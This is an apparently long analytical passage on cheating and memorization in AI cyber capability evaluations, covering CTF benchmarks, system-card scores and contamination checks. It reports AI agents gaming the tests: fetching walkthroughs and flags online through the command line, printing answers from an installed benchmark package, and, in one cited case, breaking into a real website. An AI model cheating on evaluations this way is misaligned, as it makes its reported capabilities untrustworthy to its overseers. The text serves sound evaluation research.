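CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched its old test logs for cheating and published the results in late 2025. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers implemented it, so a model can cheat without breaking an explicit rule. CAISI's *Background* to the findings explains that the evaluator's intention is what matters for a measurement, regardless of what the model understood.

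CAISI says solution contamination happens when an agent uses information that would be unavailable in the real situation a test imitates. For example, an agent tested on an old bug can sometimes download a later version of the software that contains the fix, which a programmer fixing a new bug couldn't do. CAISI caught o3 looking up fixes this way on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from past software bugs.

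On Cybench, a set of 40 CTF challenges, CAISI identified three cases in which GPT-5 succeeded by finding a walkthrough or flag online, and one in which o3 did. It found none for the other models, which included Claude Opus 4, o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1. In one case, GPT-5 used a command-line program to download walkthroughs, searched them for "HTB", the letters that mark a HackTheBox flag, and submitted the flag it found.

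GPT-5 did this without a web browser, using the command line it needed for the challenge. Removing a model's browsing tool is therefore not enough if the test machine still has a network connection.

Hamin and Edelman report that at least 0.3% of Cybench logs contain a solution obtained by cheating. Human reviewers confirmed the reported cases, but the software that selected them could have missed others. The rate is low partly because it covers all the tested models, most of which never solved a challenge by cheating. Models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. All of them tried to guess a flag on at least one challenge, and some did so in most of their attempts, but CAISI found that none of the guesses was right.

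Differences in testing may explain why CAISI found a rate of only 0.3%, while removing contaminated rollouts cut OpenAI's professional score by 40%. OpenAI tested a model that it had trained to search the web and gave it a browser, while CAISI's agents had general-purpose tools and many were older models. OpenAI also removed rollouts for hints as well as for complete solutions. Lookups depend so much on the model, its tools and its instructions that neither figure can be used to correct someone else's CTF score.

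### Ruling out danger with an inflated score

OpenAI rated deep research as Medium risk for cybersecurity, which no earlier model had reached. The offline scores were enough for that rating without any looked-up answers. The model fell short of High even under what OpenAI called its "most generous estimate", which included the contaminated attempts.

This is a good argument as far as contamination is concerned because, as with o3's result, removing any inflation would only lower a score that is already below the threshold. OpenAI did not have to define a hint or decide what to do with contaminated rollouts, so the difficulties above do not affect the result.

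The argument fails once the inflated score passes the threshold, because copied answers might account for the entire excess. With browsing, deep research had already scored 91% on the collegiate tier and 70% on the professional one, so later models had limited room to score higher and still stay below the threshold. OpenAI also did not publish the threshold, so readers can't tell how close the model came.

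Inflation distorts a claim of progress much more. OpenAI's December 2024 card gave o1 a collegiate score of 13%. Deep research scored 78 points higher with browsing and 42 points higher without it, so nearly half of the apparent improvement comes from browsing. OpenAI avoided this inflation when it described the model's progress by comparing the offline score with o1's. It called the result "nearly 3x higher", although the published figures of 55% and 13% give a ratio of more than four. It also warned that the older models had run on a slightly different version of the challenge set and that their scores might be too low.

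Looked-up answers can still distort a comparison when both models have internet access. A model that is better at searching will find more write-ups, so its score can rise faster than its hacking skill. CAISI's few cases fit this pattern, since only o3 and GPT-5 succeeded in looking up answers, and GPT-5 did so more often.

Lookups can also make a model appear to outperform people. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that a version of o3 with browsing scored 43% on ProtocolQA, the biology test adapted from a published dataset. The median for scientists with PhDs was 42%, and no other model in the comparison beat it. In July, OpenAI gave the same version a lower score after "further decontamination efforts", and every model was then below the median scientist.

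### Why "lower bound" needs a caveat

In the deep research card, OpenAI said the results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability" and immediately afterward introduced its contamination analysis. It repeated the lower-bound statement in the CTF passages for o3, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. As with o1, its reason was that testing may not bring out all of a model's ability.

That is true, but it covers only one of the errors in a score. Write S for the reported score and A for the score that the model could get, at its best, on equally difficult challenges with no published solutions. Let U be the amount that the testers failed to draw out and C the amount that contamination added. Then

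S = A − U + C.

The reported score is a lower bound on a model's real ability only if copied answers add no more points than the testers miss. For example, if a model's real ability is 50%, but testers miss 5 points of it and copied answers add 12, the reported score is 57%, which is 7 points too high.

OpenAI had evidence of both errors. It adjusted the settings and tools by hand to get better offline results from a version of deep research without the final safety training, so the original set-up had left some ability unused. It did not make the same adjustment for runs with browsing or for other models. Removing contaminated rollouts lowered the released model's professional pass@1 by 12 points. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of U to compare with this drop, so readers can't tell whether the browsing scores understate or overstate what the model could do on new challenges.

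Rearranging the same equation as A = S + U − C shows a weakness in the ruling-out argument. Suppose the threshold is 80%, the reported score is 70%, contamination added 20 points and the testers failed to draw out 35 points. The model's real ability is then 85%, which is above the threshold even though the reported score is below it. So an inflated score rules out danger only if the testers drew out most of the model's ability, and the lower-bound statement is an admission that they may not have.

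A more accurate claim would cover only what a model can do on these public challenges with the access it had during the test. Even an offline score needs this caveat, because C includes solutions remembered from training.

### Controlling access to the internet

From o3 onwards, OpenAI chose the simplest remedy and published only offline CTF results, even for ChatGPT agent, which is built around a browser. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but they no longer reflect how people, including attackers, would use the model. OpenAI's finding that browsing added little skill supports this choice for the early version of o3 used in deep research. A later model might use documentation much better, and offline scores would not show that improvement.

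CAISI found that agents used the internet mostly to install software, and sometimes for legitimate research, such as reading documentation or consulting FactorDB, a database of factorised numbers that helps with some cryptography challenges. It therefore allowed software installation and access to a list of approved sites in its own cyber tests. It made its coding tests fully offline.

An approved list of sites is safer than a blocklist, which blocks only the sites someone thought to include. Blocking can still have a large effect if one site hosts many of the answers. CAISI cites a Scale AI experiment in which blocking Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are stored, lowered performance by about 15%.

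For ProtocolQA, OpenAI removes blocked sites from the model's browsing results, runs a classifier over the rollouts to flag signs of cheating, and has people review every flagged rollout. Its GPT-5 card of August 2025 describes this procedure, which OpenAI repeated for GPT-5.2 in December. The human review catches false alarms, but it misses any cheating that the classifier fails to flag, unless OpenAI also checks a sample of the unflagged rollouts. OpenAI does not mention doing so or report how many rollouts the classifier flagged.

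In February 2025, OpenAI said it was investing in these tools for tests with answers online, and CTFs were its main example of the problem. The CTF passages in the later GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 cards don't mention browsing. The models were probably offline, given OpenAI's earlier practice, but readers have to assume this.

Other testers leave the same gap. SWE-bench Verified's documentation did not specify whether to allow internet access, so CAISI learned from other testers' transcripts that they had run the benchmark without access while it had run it with access. Inspect Evals' ready-made version of Cybench can run with either filtered web domains or unrestricted network access, so two laboratories can report scores under the same name for quite different tests. ExecutiveGov reports that draft CAISI guidance describes internet access as a particularly consequential choice because of the contamination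 risk.

CAISI also changed its instructions to models. It had not previously told them that looking up Cybench flags and walkthroughs was against the rules, so some of the behaviour it classed as cheating broke no stated rule. Clearer instructions make transcripts easier to judge, but CAISI recommends enforcing them too, because otherwise a model that ignores a rule would score higher than one that follows it.

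A statement that a test was offline is more convincing if the developer also checked the network logs or transcripts, because some test environments meant to be isolated turned out to have internet access (OpenAI, 2026).

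## Testing whether a model remembered the solutions

Testing a model offline prevents it from looking up answers, but it may still remember solutions from training. For example, a model attacking the online shop from a machine with no internet access may type the right fragment of query code on its first try if its training data included a write-up of the shop. The transcript will then look like the work of a skilled player.

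OpenAI reported no memorization check with its tiered CTF scores, although Anthropic has run one for coding tests. Outside researchers have tried several checks on public challenges. They have compared results on old and new challenges, asked models for flags without giving them the challenge, altered challenges, and searched transcripts for answers that the model's earlier work didn't explain.

### Comparing challenges from before and after the cutoff

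A model can't have memorized the solution to a challenge written after its training data ended. If it does much better on challenges from before that cutoff than on later ones, memorization is one possible reason.

The cutoff can be hard to determine. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, lists stated cutoffs as late as June 2026, for Anthropic's current models. Some developers give one date for pre-training, when a model learns from a large body of text, and a later one for the post-training that refines it. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, the dates are September 2025 and May 2026. A tester who used the earlier date would treat eight months of possibly familiar challenges as unseen. The reviewers found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot, so a tester would first have to estimate one by testing what the model knows.

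*Beyond Passing Tests* also warns that cutoffs in mid-2026 leave only a few months of newer tasks. The shortage should be less severe for CTFs than for coding tests, because organisers constantly produce new challenges. Lee and colleagues counted 192 online competitions between January and August 2025, or about 24 a month.

The bigger problem is that new challenges may be harder or easier than old ones, which is why Lee and colleagues could not attribute the gap between old and live challenges to contamination. All three models did between 2.2 and 2.4 times as well on the old challenges, and they finished in the same order on both sets. The models come from three companies with different training data, so if memory caused most of the gap, one might expect the gap to vary more. Its uniformity makes a difference in difficulty look slightly more likely, but this is weak evidence because each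 pairing of a model with an agent program solved only 9 to 17 live challenges, judging by the percentages.

Comparing two models with different training cutoffs would help separate memory from difficulty. According to Lee and colleagues, GPT-4.1's cutoff is June 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's is early 2025, so only Gemini could have memorized challenges from autumn 2024. If those challenges were hard, they would be hard for both models. Memory would be a likely explanation if Gemini did unusually well compared with GPT-4.1 on those challenges but not on older or newer ones. A developer with several generations of models could make this comparison using results it already has, provided it knows when each challenge first appeared.

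Testers can also split challenges by whether a solution is online. *AICrypto* did this and found no advantage on challenges with official solutions. It also searched the web for each of its 135 multiple-choice questions and compared the question with the top ten results. At most 12 questions shared 30% or more of their word sequences with a page. This kind of search is a useful check on where questions come from, and a developer could easily run one for CTF write-ups, but it doesn't measure whether a model remembers the public material.

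### Asking for the flag without the challenge

Another check is to give the model only a challenge's description and ask for the flag. Without any files or a server, the model has nothing to hack, so a correct answer must come from memory or a lucky guess.

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models remembered the flags for 88 reverse-engineering challenges from NYU CTF Bench and picoCTF, a competition aimed at high-school students. Claude Opus 4.7 produced 7.4% of the picoCTF flags exactly, or two of the 27 challenges implied by the published percentages. It also gave seven answers (25.9%) that shared at least four consecutive characters with the real flag. GPT-5 matched part of seven flags and a Codex model matched part of five, but neither produced a complete one. On the NYU challenges, no model produced a complete flag, and partial matches never exceeded 3.3%.

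A complete match is strong evidence that the model remembered the flag, because most flags are too long to guess. Partial matches are less convincing, since organisers often write flags as phrases that play on the challenge's theme. The NYU challenge "target_practice", whose description begins "Aim carefully", has a flag that spells "you're a master aimer" with some letters replaced by digits. A model could guess a few characters of that flag without having seen it.

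Testers can estimate how much guessing contributes by asking the same question about challenges the model can't have seen. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a coding experiment that made a similar comparison. Given only a bug's description, models named the faulty file with up to 76% accuracy on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% on other software projects. Without the second figure, a reader might attribute the whole 76% to memory.

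A model that fails to recite a flag may still remember how to solve the challenge. Opus 4.7 solved 25 of the 27 picoCTF challenges in the ordinary test, and the two flags it recited can explain only two of those successes. The check cannot show whether remembered write-ups helped with the other 23. Recall may also depend on a cue that the description lacks, such as a distinctive line in the challenge's code.

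Recall may also be rare. If a model recalls a flag in one attempt out of 16, a tester who asks once will miss the recall 94% of the time. The tester would have to ask 47 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Changing the challenge

Replacing a challenge's flag is a simple way to catch a model reciting a memorized one. If the model submits the old flag, that flag can't have come from the altered challenge, and if the test was offline, it must have come from training. But the model can still use a remembered method to find the new flag, as the CTF-Dojo results suggest.

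Benkraouda and colleagues tested whether models relied on the wording around a challenge. They renamed challenges or paraphrased the descriptions by hand, left the files alone, and reran each model on the challenges it had already solved. On picoCTF, no model lost more than 5 points. The losses on the NYU challenges were larger:

| Model | Loss after renaming, points | Loss after paraphrasing, points |
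|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Codex | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5 | 30.0 | 25.0 |

Oddly, the models' scores fell most on the challenges whose flags they could not recite. A familiar name may help a model recall a method rather than a flag. But some of the loss is probably chance, because Benkraouda and colleagues gave each model one attempt per challenge and then reran only the successes, some of which were lucky. If GPT-5 solves each of those NYU challenges in 70% of its attempts, it will lose 30 points on average when its successes are rerun with no changes. PicoCTF is easier, so models solve its challenges more reliably and lose less by chance on a rerun. Rerunning the unaltered challenges as well would show how much of the loss came from the new names. The sample is also small, since GPT-5's 30-point loss appears to represent six challenges out of 20.

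Benkraouda and colleagues concluded that memorization and real analysis coexist. The evidence for real analysis is stronger, because most solutions survived the changes.

A model might recognise a challenge from its code even if the challenge is renamed. *Capture the Flags* (2026) therefore proposes automatically rewriting the code to produce a family of challenges. The versions differ in structure, variable and function names, and how heavily the code is obscured, but the same attack works on all of them. A model that only recognises the original should fail on many of the other versions. However, a model that has never seen the original might also fail on them, because obscured code is harder to understand, and a model that remembers the attack can use it on every version.

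Lee and colleagues kept the challenges the same but told an agent, "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment." With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent's successes on NYU CTF Bench fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, a drop of 29%. They say this suggests that contamination explains a significant part of the original score.

That reading is doubtful because "any pre-trained knowledge", taken literally, covers everything a model knows about hacking, so a model that followed the instruction might do worse on a challenge it had never seen. Using the same instruction in a live competition would test this. If scores fell there too, the drop on the old challenges would be weak evidence that the model had remembered the solutions. It is also unclear whether a model can ignore what it remembers when told to.

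### Reading transcripts for unexplained answers

An agent that looks up a solution leaves evidence in its transcript. When Lee and colleagues gave an agent a web search tool, its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. Their logs contained 71 cases of cheating, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag. In one case it installed the benchmark's Python package and used it to print the answer. Reviewers at NIST used a similar method to catch o3 and GPT-5 cheating.

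A model can remember a solution without running any command, so reviewers have to look for gaps in the run, such as the lack of any step that could have revealed the flag before the model submitted it. The EnIGMA researchers flagged runs in which a model submitted the flag in a single step or without analysis. Benkraouda and colleagues point out that this check catches only the most blatant recall.

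Missing analysis does not always mean that a model remembered the solution. Benkraouda and colleagues recorded which of eight stages of reverse engineering each run reached. Most of the picoCTF challenges in their study are based on source code, which a solver can read directly. This may explain why models took the program apart with a disassembler or decompiler in only 6% of successful picoCTF runs, compared with 36% of failed ones. On the harder NYU challenges, models recognised the program's central algorithm in 76% of successful runs and 46% of failed ones, as one would expect if understanding the program helped them find the flag.

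Outsiders often see only part of a model's work. Reworr and colleagues had no access to GPT-5's internal reasoning, so they had to reconstruct how it might have reached its solutions. OpenAI could search that reasoning for remembered write-ups, but a model may use a write-up without mentioning it.

A transcript gives the best evidence that a model didn't remember the solution when its solution differs from every published one, like the shortcut o1-preview found. If the solution matches a published write-up step for step, the model may have remembered it or found the natural way to solve the challenge.

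### How 12 attempts magnify rare recall

Memory can add a lot to a model's pass@12 score even if the model rarely remembers a flag. In OpenAI's (2025) results for o3 and o4-mini, one success in 16 rollouts earns 75% of the credit for a challenge under the standard estimator described earlier, or full credit if OpenAI chose the best 12 rollouts.

Suppose a test has 100 challenges, and the model remembers the flags for 20 that it cannot otherwise solve, each in one rollout out of 16. Its pass@1 rises by only 20 × 1/16 = 1.25 percentage points. Its pass@12 rises by 15 points under the standard estimator, or by 20 if OpenAI used the best 12 rollouts. The table shows the increases if the model remembers each flag more often.

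| Rollouts with recall, out of 16 | Points added to pass@1 | Points added to pass@12, standard estimator | Points added to pass@12, best 12 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 15 | 20 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 19 | 20 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 8 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Recalling a solution in every rollout adds at most a third more to pass@12 than recalling it in one rollout out of 16, but it adds 16 times as much to pass@1. A model that only occasionally recalls many of the solutions could therefore get a pass@12 score close to that of a model that recalls them every time.

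The example somewhat overstates the rise in pass@12 because it assumes exactly one recall per challenge. If each rollout instead has a 1 in 16 chance of recall, some challenges will have none and others several. Pass@12 then rises on average by 11 points under the standard estimator and 13 points using the best 12 rollouts. This is still about nine or ten times the rise in pass@1.

Pass@12 magnifies rare skill in the same way, which is useful because an attacker who can try 12 times needs only one success. A large gap between pass@12 and pass@1 is therefore not a sign of contamination in itself, but it helps a developer choose which transcripts to read. In the example, 20 of the 1,600 rollouts are contaminated, and they are easy to find because each is the only success on its challenge. OpenAI could check such isolated successes and publish pass@1 next to pass@12 without revealing anything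 about the challenges.

### Private challenges from Pattern Labs

OpenAI's system cards also contain results from outside testers who used other challenges. Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, tested o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 in three areas: avoiding detection, attacking simulated networks, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. OpenAI published the results for o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 and those for GPT-5 in August.

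| Model | Easy, solved | Medium, solved | Hard, solved | Average success: evasion / network attack / vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 of 19 | 7 of 13 | 0 of 4 | 51 / 29 / 29% |
| o4-mini | 14 of 19 | 9 of 13 | 0 of 4 | 51 / 25 / 34% |
| GPT-5 | 17 of 18 | 8 of 14 | 0 of 4 | 51 / 49 / 35% |

Pattern Labs ran each challenge several times, so "solved" presumably means solved at least once. By that measure, o3 solved 23 of 36 challenges (64%), although its average success rates were between 29% and 51%. So a gap between the two measures is normal even on mostly private challenges.

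Neither card states whether anyone had published these challenges. Irregular explains elsewhere that it developed most of its cyber challenges in-house because models tend to memorize solutions to open datasets, and in its account of the GPT-5 test it refers to an "internal suite". Most of the 36 challenges in OpenAI's cards were therefore probably unpublished, but some may have been public, and nobody has said how many. The flags are usually random strings of letters and digits, so a model could not guess them from a challenge's theme.

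If the challenges were new, o3's results are good evidence that it had real skill. Irregular defines a medium challenge as one that takes several steps, such as combining several vulnerabilities, which resembles OpenAI's requirement for the professional tier. o3 solved 7 of the 13 medium challenges (54%) and 59% of OpenAI's professional ones. The similarity may be a coincidence, since Irregular and OpenAI set their levels independently and 13 challenges give only a very rough estimate. But the similar scores make it harder to argue that o3's professional score was mostly memory.

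The failures on the hard challenges are also less informative than they look, because there were only four. A model that could solve half of all such challenges would still fail all four about 6% of the time.

A private challenge can also become public after a test. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI described both the ideal solution to one of the network challenges, NAS-Proxy, and GPT-5's own solution. The flag was on a computer that regularly read its connection settings from an unprotected file server. GPT-5 first tried to attack the computer directly and failed. It then found the file server, read the logs, and worked out that it could change the settings to route the computer's traffic through itself. It forged a certificate that the computer would trust and asked for the flag. The false start suggests that GPT-5 was working out the solution, but later models may have read about the challenge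 in training. In *Evaluating GPT-5.2 Thinking*, Irregular also publicly discussed a challenge from its next round of tests.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did much better, succeeding in 73% of attempts at evasion, 100% at network attacks and 83% at vulnerability research. But GPT-5 had 50 turns, or exchanges with the test environment, to solve each challenge, and GPT-5.2 had 1,000. GPT-5 therefore could not have completed an attack that needed 60 turns. OpenAI also stopped giving the number of challenges solved at each difficulty level and did not say whether NAS-Proxy was still in the suite. The improvement could come from the model, the extra turns or changes to the suite, and the published figures do not separate these causes.

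Irregular's account of GPT-5.2 includes the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones, and is lower when a model succeeds reliably. It ranged from $3.7 for network attacks to $12.9 for evasion. A model that remembers a flag in only one of 16 runs has a high cost per success, because that one success carries the cost of all 16 runs, but its pass@12 is almost as high as that of a model that solves the challenge reliably.

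More recently, Irregular has used tests with no prepared solution to memorize. Its FrontierCyber suite gives a model a security objective without a planted vulnerability or an intended way in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the highest level, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so a human's difficulty rating may be a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

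Private challenges also need isolation. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of CTF-style tests that Irregular meant to run offline but accidentally connected to the internet. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real domain, and the model broke into the real website. The connection matters less for contamination here than it would for public challenges, because a model can't look up a write-up that nobody has published, but it still means the model wasn't taking the test Irregular had designed.

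### Live competitions

A developer cannot have trained a model on write-ups of a live competition's challenges, because players haven't written them yet. Reworr and colleagues at Palisade Research entered GPT-5 in three live competitions in 2025. It placed 25th of 368 teams in the ASIS qualifier, 49th of 474 in CorCTF and 43rd of 518 in snakeCTF. The researchers pasted challenges into ChatGPT or used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a solution from ChatGPT failed, they gave it the error message.

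One of the challenges GPT-5 solved, Empties, gave players 19 signed messages and the source code of the program that had signed them. The program hid its secret key by combining it with noise, a stream of random ones and zeros. But for any given bit of the key, about 42% of the relevant noise values were ones, instead of the half expected from perfect noise. GPT-5 found a way to add up 760 values for each bit so that this bias revealed whether the bit was a one or a zero. GPT-5 took 35 minutes and two requests. Only 32 teams solved the challenge, and their median time was almost six hours.

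A high score on new challenges is much better evidence of skill than a high score on old ones. Reworr and colleagues write that using new challenges ruled out memorization, which is true of memorized flags and write-ups. A new challenge can still reuse an old idea, but human players who spot the resemblance get credit for their experience, and there is no obvious reason to treat a model differently.

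The rankings are harder to interpret. GPT-5 solved 10 challenges in the three events combined, and Reworr and colleagues do not give the total number available. Finishing ahead of 93% of teams depends on who else entered and how many of them solved only one or two challenges, so it is not equivalent to a score of 93%.

Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions between February and June 2025. Two were network-defence contests. The results of the other five varied enormously.

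| Competition | Date (2025) | Solved | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF | March | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| HackTheBox AI vs Human | March | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| PlaidCTF | April | 0 | Not given |
| DEF CON CTF qualifier | April | 0 | Not given |
| Airbnb's invitational | June | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

Claude solved 95% of the challenges in one competition and none in another a few weeks later. Contamination cannot explain this difference because all of the challenges were new to Claude. Difficulty explains most of it, since about 70% of the teams in PlaidCTF also solved nothing. Conditions also differed. In PicoCTF, Claude progressed most slowly while a researcher was typing the challenges into a chat window, and it did far better once it had access to Kali Linux. At the HackTheBox event, the researcher in charge started Claude 32 minutes late, which lowered its ranking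 by several places.

An earlier version of Claude had solved 78% of the PicoCTF competition's challenges when they were new. Opus 4.7's 93% on older picoCTF challenges could therefore be explained without memory, even though it had memorized at least two of the flags. The comparison is loose because the older set contained only reverse engineering challenges.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

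The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own CTF tasks in four difficulty tiers, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 73% on the expert tier. No model had completed a task in that tier before April 2025. AISI ran each model an average of five times per expert task, with up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run.

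In a later test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert tasks in a 95-task suite, ahead of Mythos Preview at 68.6%, GPT-5.4 at 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. All four percentages are consistent with 105 runs per model, such as five runs on each of 21 tasks. If so, GPT-5.5 had only three more successful runs than Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's score had changed by more than the gap between the two models since April, possibly because AISI had changed the set of tasks.

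AISI reports average success rates, which are equivalent to pass@1, so rare recall can't add much to them. In the earlier example, it would add 1.25 points instead of 15 or 20. Frequent recall would still inflate the scores, and AISI does not specify in its account of the Mythos Preview test whether the tasks were unpublished. Many were probably new, because AISI developed its advanced tasks with two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. But AISI has used the suite to test many models, so it should also say whether any solutions have since become public.

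### Why new results cannot correct an old score

It is tempting to subtract a model's score on unseen challenges from its score on public ones and call the difference contamination. The equation from the previous section, S = A − U + C, shows why this fails. Write it once for the old public set and once for the new unseen set, where C is zero. Subtracting one from the other gives

S(old) − S(new) = [A(old) − A(new)] − [U(old) − U(new)] + C(old).

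The first bracket is the difference in difficulty, measured by the model's best possible score on each set. The second is the difference in how much ability the testers failed to draw out. Only the last term is contamination. Claude's results show that the first bracket can be as large as 95 points, and the change from 50 turns to 1,000 could greatly affect the second.

The live results also come from different models than most of the old scores. GPT-5's performance in autumn 2025 does not show how much o1 had memorized in 2024, and a developer can't apply one model's contamination rate to another with different training data. Outsiders sometimes can't go back and test an old model. Lee and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of their changed-instruction experiment because Anthropic had deprecated the original version.

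A developer that still has the old model could give it new challenges as difficult as the old ones, with the same tools and number of attempts. It could match difficulty using competition records, because organisers often publish how many teams solved each challenge. That would be more precise than the weights Lee and colleagues gave to whole competitions.

Even records of how many teams solved each challenge are becoming a less reliable measure of difficulty. Reworr and colleagues observed that at least a quarter of the participants at one 2025 event used AI. A challenge that 10% of teams solve with AI help is probably harder than one that 10% solved without it in 2019. A developer that treated the two as equally difficult would underestimate the new challenge and attribute too much of the model's lower score on it to contamination of the old one.

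## Checking what Anthropic's reports disclose

Anthropic tests its Claude models on both public and private hacking challenges. Its main public source is Cybench, the 40-challenge set on which CAISI found GPT-5 and o3 looking up answers. Because Anthropic names this source, outsiders can estimate the challenges' age and look for write-ups, which they cannot do for OpenAI's set.

The table compares three Anthropic system cards from 2025: the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (together, Claude 4), and the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. The counts leave out the large simulated networks that Anthropic also used.

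| Card | Cybench challenges | Other CTF challenges | Difficulty labels | Stated source of the other challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34 | 33 | SOLVE score | 13 "guaranteed absent from training data", 8 more custom-made, 4 from recent competitions, no specific source for 8 |
| Claude 4 | 39 | At least 19 | SOLVE score | 4 custom-built, otherwise only a general reference to expert partners |
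| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 23 | First solve time for Cybench, SOLVE score for the rest | Private, developed with Irregular |

In all of these cyber chapters, Anthropic groups challenges by technical category, such as web or cryptography, rather than by OpenAI's high-school, collegiate and professional tiers. It rates most of them with SOLVE, a scoring system from Irregular. A SOLVE score runs from 0 to 10 and depends on how complex the code is, how hard the weakness is to find and exploit, and how much specialist knowledge the solver needs. Scores below 4 count as easy, from 4 to below 7 as medium, from 7 to below 9 as hard, and 9 or above as expert.

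Those bands have stayed the same, but Anthropic's estimates of the human effort behind them have changed. It put an easy challenge at under three hours in the 3.7 Sonnet card and under an hour and a half in the Claude 4 card, where it called the estimates very rough. For Sonnet 4.5, it sorted the Cybench challenges by how fast people had solved them in competition, counting under 21 minutes as easy and over an hour and a half as hard. "Hard" therefore has two meanings in that card, and neither matches OpenAI's professional tier.

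The Claude 4 card also makes it hard to separate public challenges from private ones, because Anthropic included the Cybench results in its category scores. Opus 4 solved 31 of the 58 challenges in the five categories with published scores, and Sonnet 4 solved 25. Each also solved 22 of the 39 Cybench challenges. At least nine of Opus 4's 31 successes and at least three of Sonnet 4's 25 must have come from outside Cybench. The real numbers may be higher, because some of the 22 may be miscellaneous or forensics challenges, for which Anthropic published no scores.

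Opus 4's lead of six must also come from outside Cybench, unless Sonnet 4 did better on the Cybench challenges in the two missing categories. So the models tied on the public challenges and probably differed on the others. That could happen if both had memorized much the same write-ups, or if few Cybench challenges were at the right difficulty to separate them. If Anthropic had published the private results separately, as it did for 3.7 Sonnet, readers could have looked into this.

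### How old the Cybench challenges are

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) built Cybench from 40 challenges used in four competitions, and they describe all 40 as "professional-level". This label is unrelated to OpenAI's professional tier. They chose challenges that cover a wide range of difficulty, and Anthropic's easy group consists of those that at least one team solved in less than 21 minutes.

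Zhang and colleagues measure difficulty by first solve time, which is how long the first team to solve a challenge took in the original competition. The longest is nearly 25 hours, according to aiworld.eu. Unlike an expert's rating, a first solve time is a record of what people did. But it is the fastest team's time, so it depends on who entered, and it presumably includes time teams spent sleeping or working on something else.

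First solve times could also help detect memorization. A model that works out its solutions should do worse on challenges that took people longer. Remembering write-ups would weaken that pattern, because an attack that took people 20 hours to find may take only a page to explain. Anthropic broke down Sonnet 4.5's results by first solve time, but it used the breakdown to compare models and did not discuss memorization.

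The Cybench website calls the challenges "recent" but gives no dates for the competitions. Recency would have offered some protection against contamination when Zhang and colleagues tested the models of 2024. The Cybench paper came out in August 2024, so no challenge can be newer than that. The table compares that date with the end of the training data for several Claude models. The date in the last row is the latest that *Beyond Passing Tests* lists for Anthropic.

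| Model | Training data ends | Minimum age of every Cybench challenge by then |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | November 2024 | 3 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 11 months |
| Anthropic's current models | June 2026 | 22 months |

No Cybench challenge was unseen, in the sense used here, for any of these models. Anthropic says 3.7 Sonnet was trained on web data through November 2024 and has a "knowledge cut-off" at the end of October, meaning its knowledge is reliable up to then. The November date matters more for contamination, because one write-up in the last month of data could be enough to contaminate a challenge.

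Cybench probably added to the material online about its challenges. Zhang and colleagues broke the challenges into subtasks, each with a question and an answer, to give models partial credit. They released their code "along with all the details of our runs". A web crawl after August 2024 could therefore have collected step-by-step questions and answers for a challenge and a record of another model solving it, as well as the players' write-ups.

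### From 44% to 100%

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 15 of 34 Cybench challenges at least once (44%), one more than its predecessor. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each solved 22 of 39 (56%) with 30 attempts per challenge. Sonnet 4.5 solved more than 80% of 37 (at least 30) with the same number of attempts.

The 2026 scores are close to the maximum even at pass@1. *Section 3*, an outside summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these scores for a subset of 35 challenges. The number of attempts comes from the same site's page on Cybench.

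| Model | Pass@1 | Attempts per challenge | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.89 | 30 | 1,050 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.96 | 30 | 1,050 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 30 | 1,050 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.00 | 10 | 350 |

A score of 1.00, rounded to two decimal places, allows up to five failures in Opus 4.6's 1,050 runs and one in Mythos Preview's 350. Aiworld.eu describes Opus 4.6's result as about 100% at pass@30 and presents Mythos Preview as the model that reached that level on the first attempt. The pass@30 figure is compatible with the reported pass@1, because a model with a perfect pass@1 also has a perfect pass@30. But *Section 3* gives both models the same pass@1, which contradicts the claim of progress.

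Anthropic also left out some challenges, so a perfect score on 35 is consistent with anything from 87.5% to 100% on the full 40. Anthropic attributes the recent omissions to infrastructure problems, a plausible reason with no obvious connection to contamination. But the subset has changed from 34 challenges to 39 to 37 to 35, so small differences in score between cards may not reflect differences between the models.

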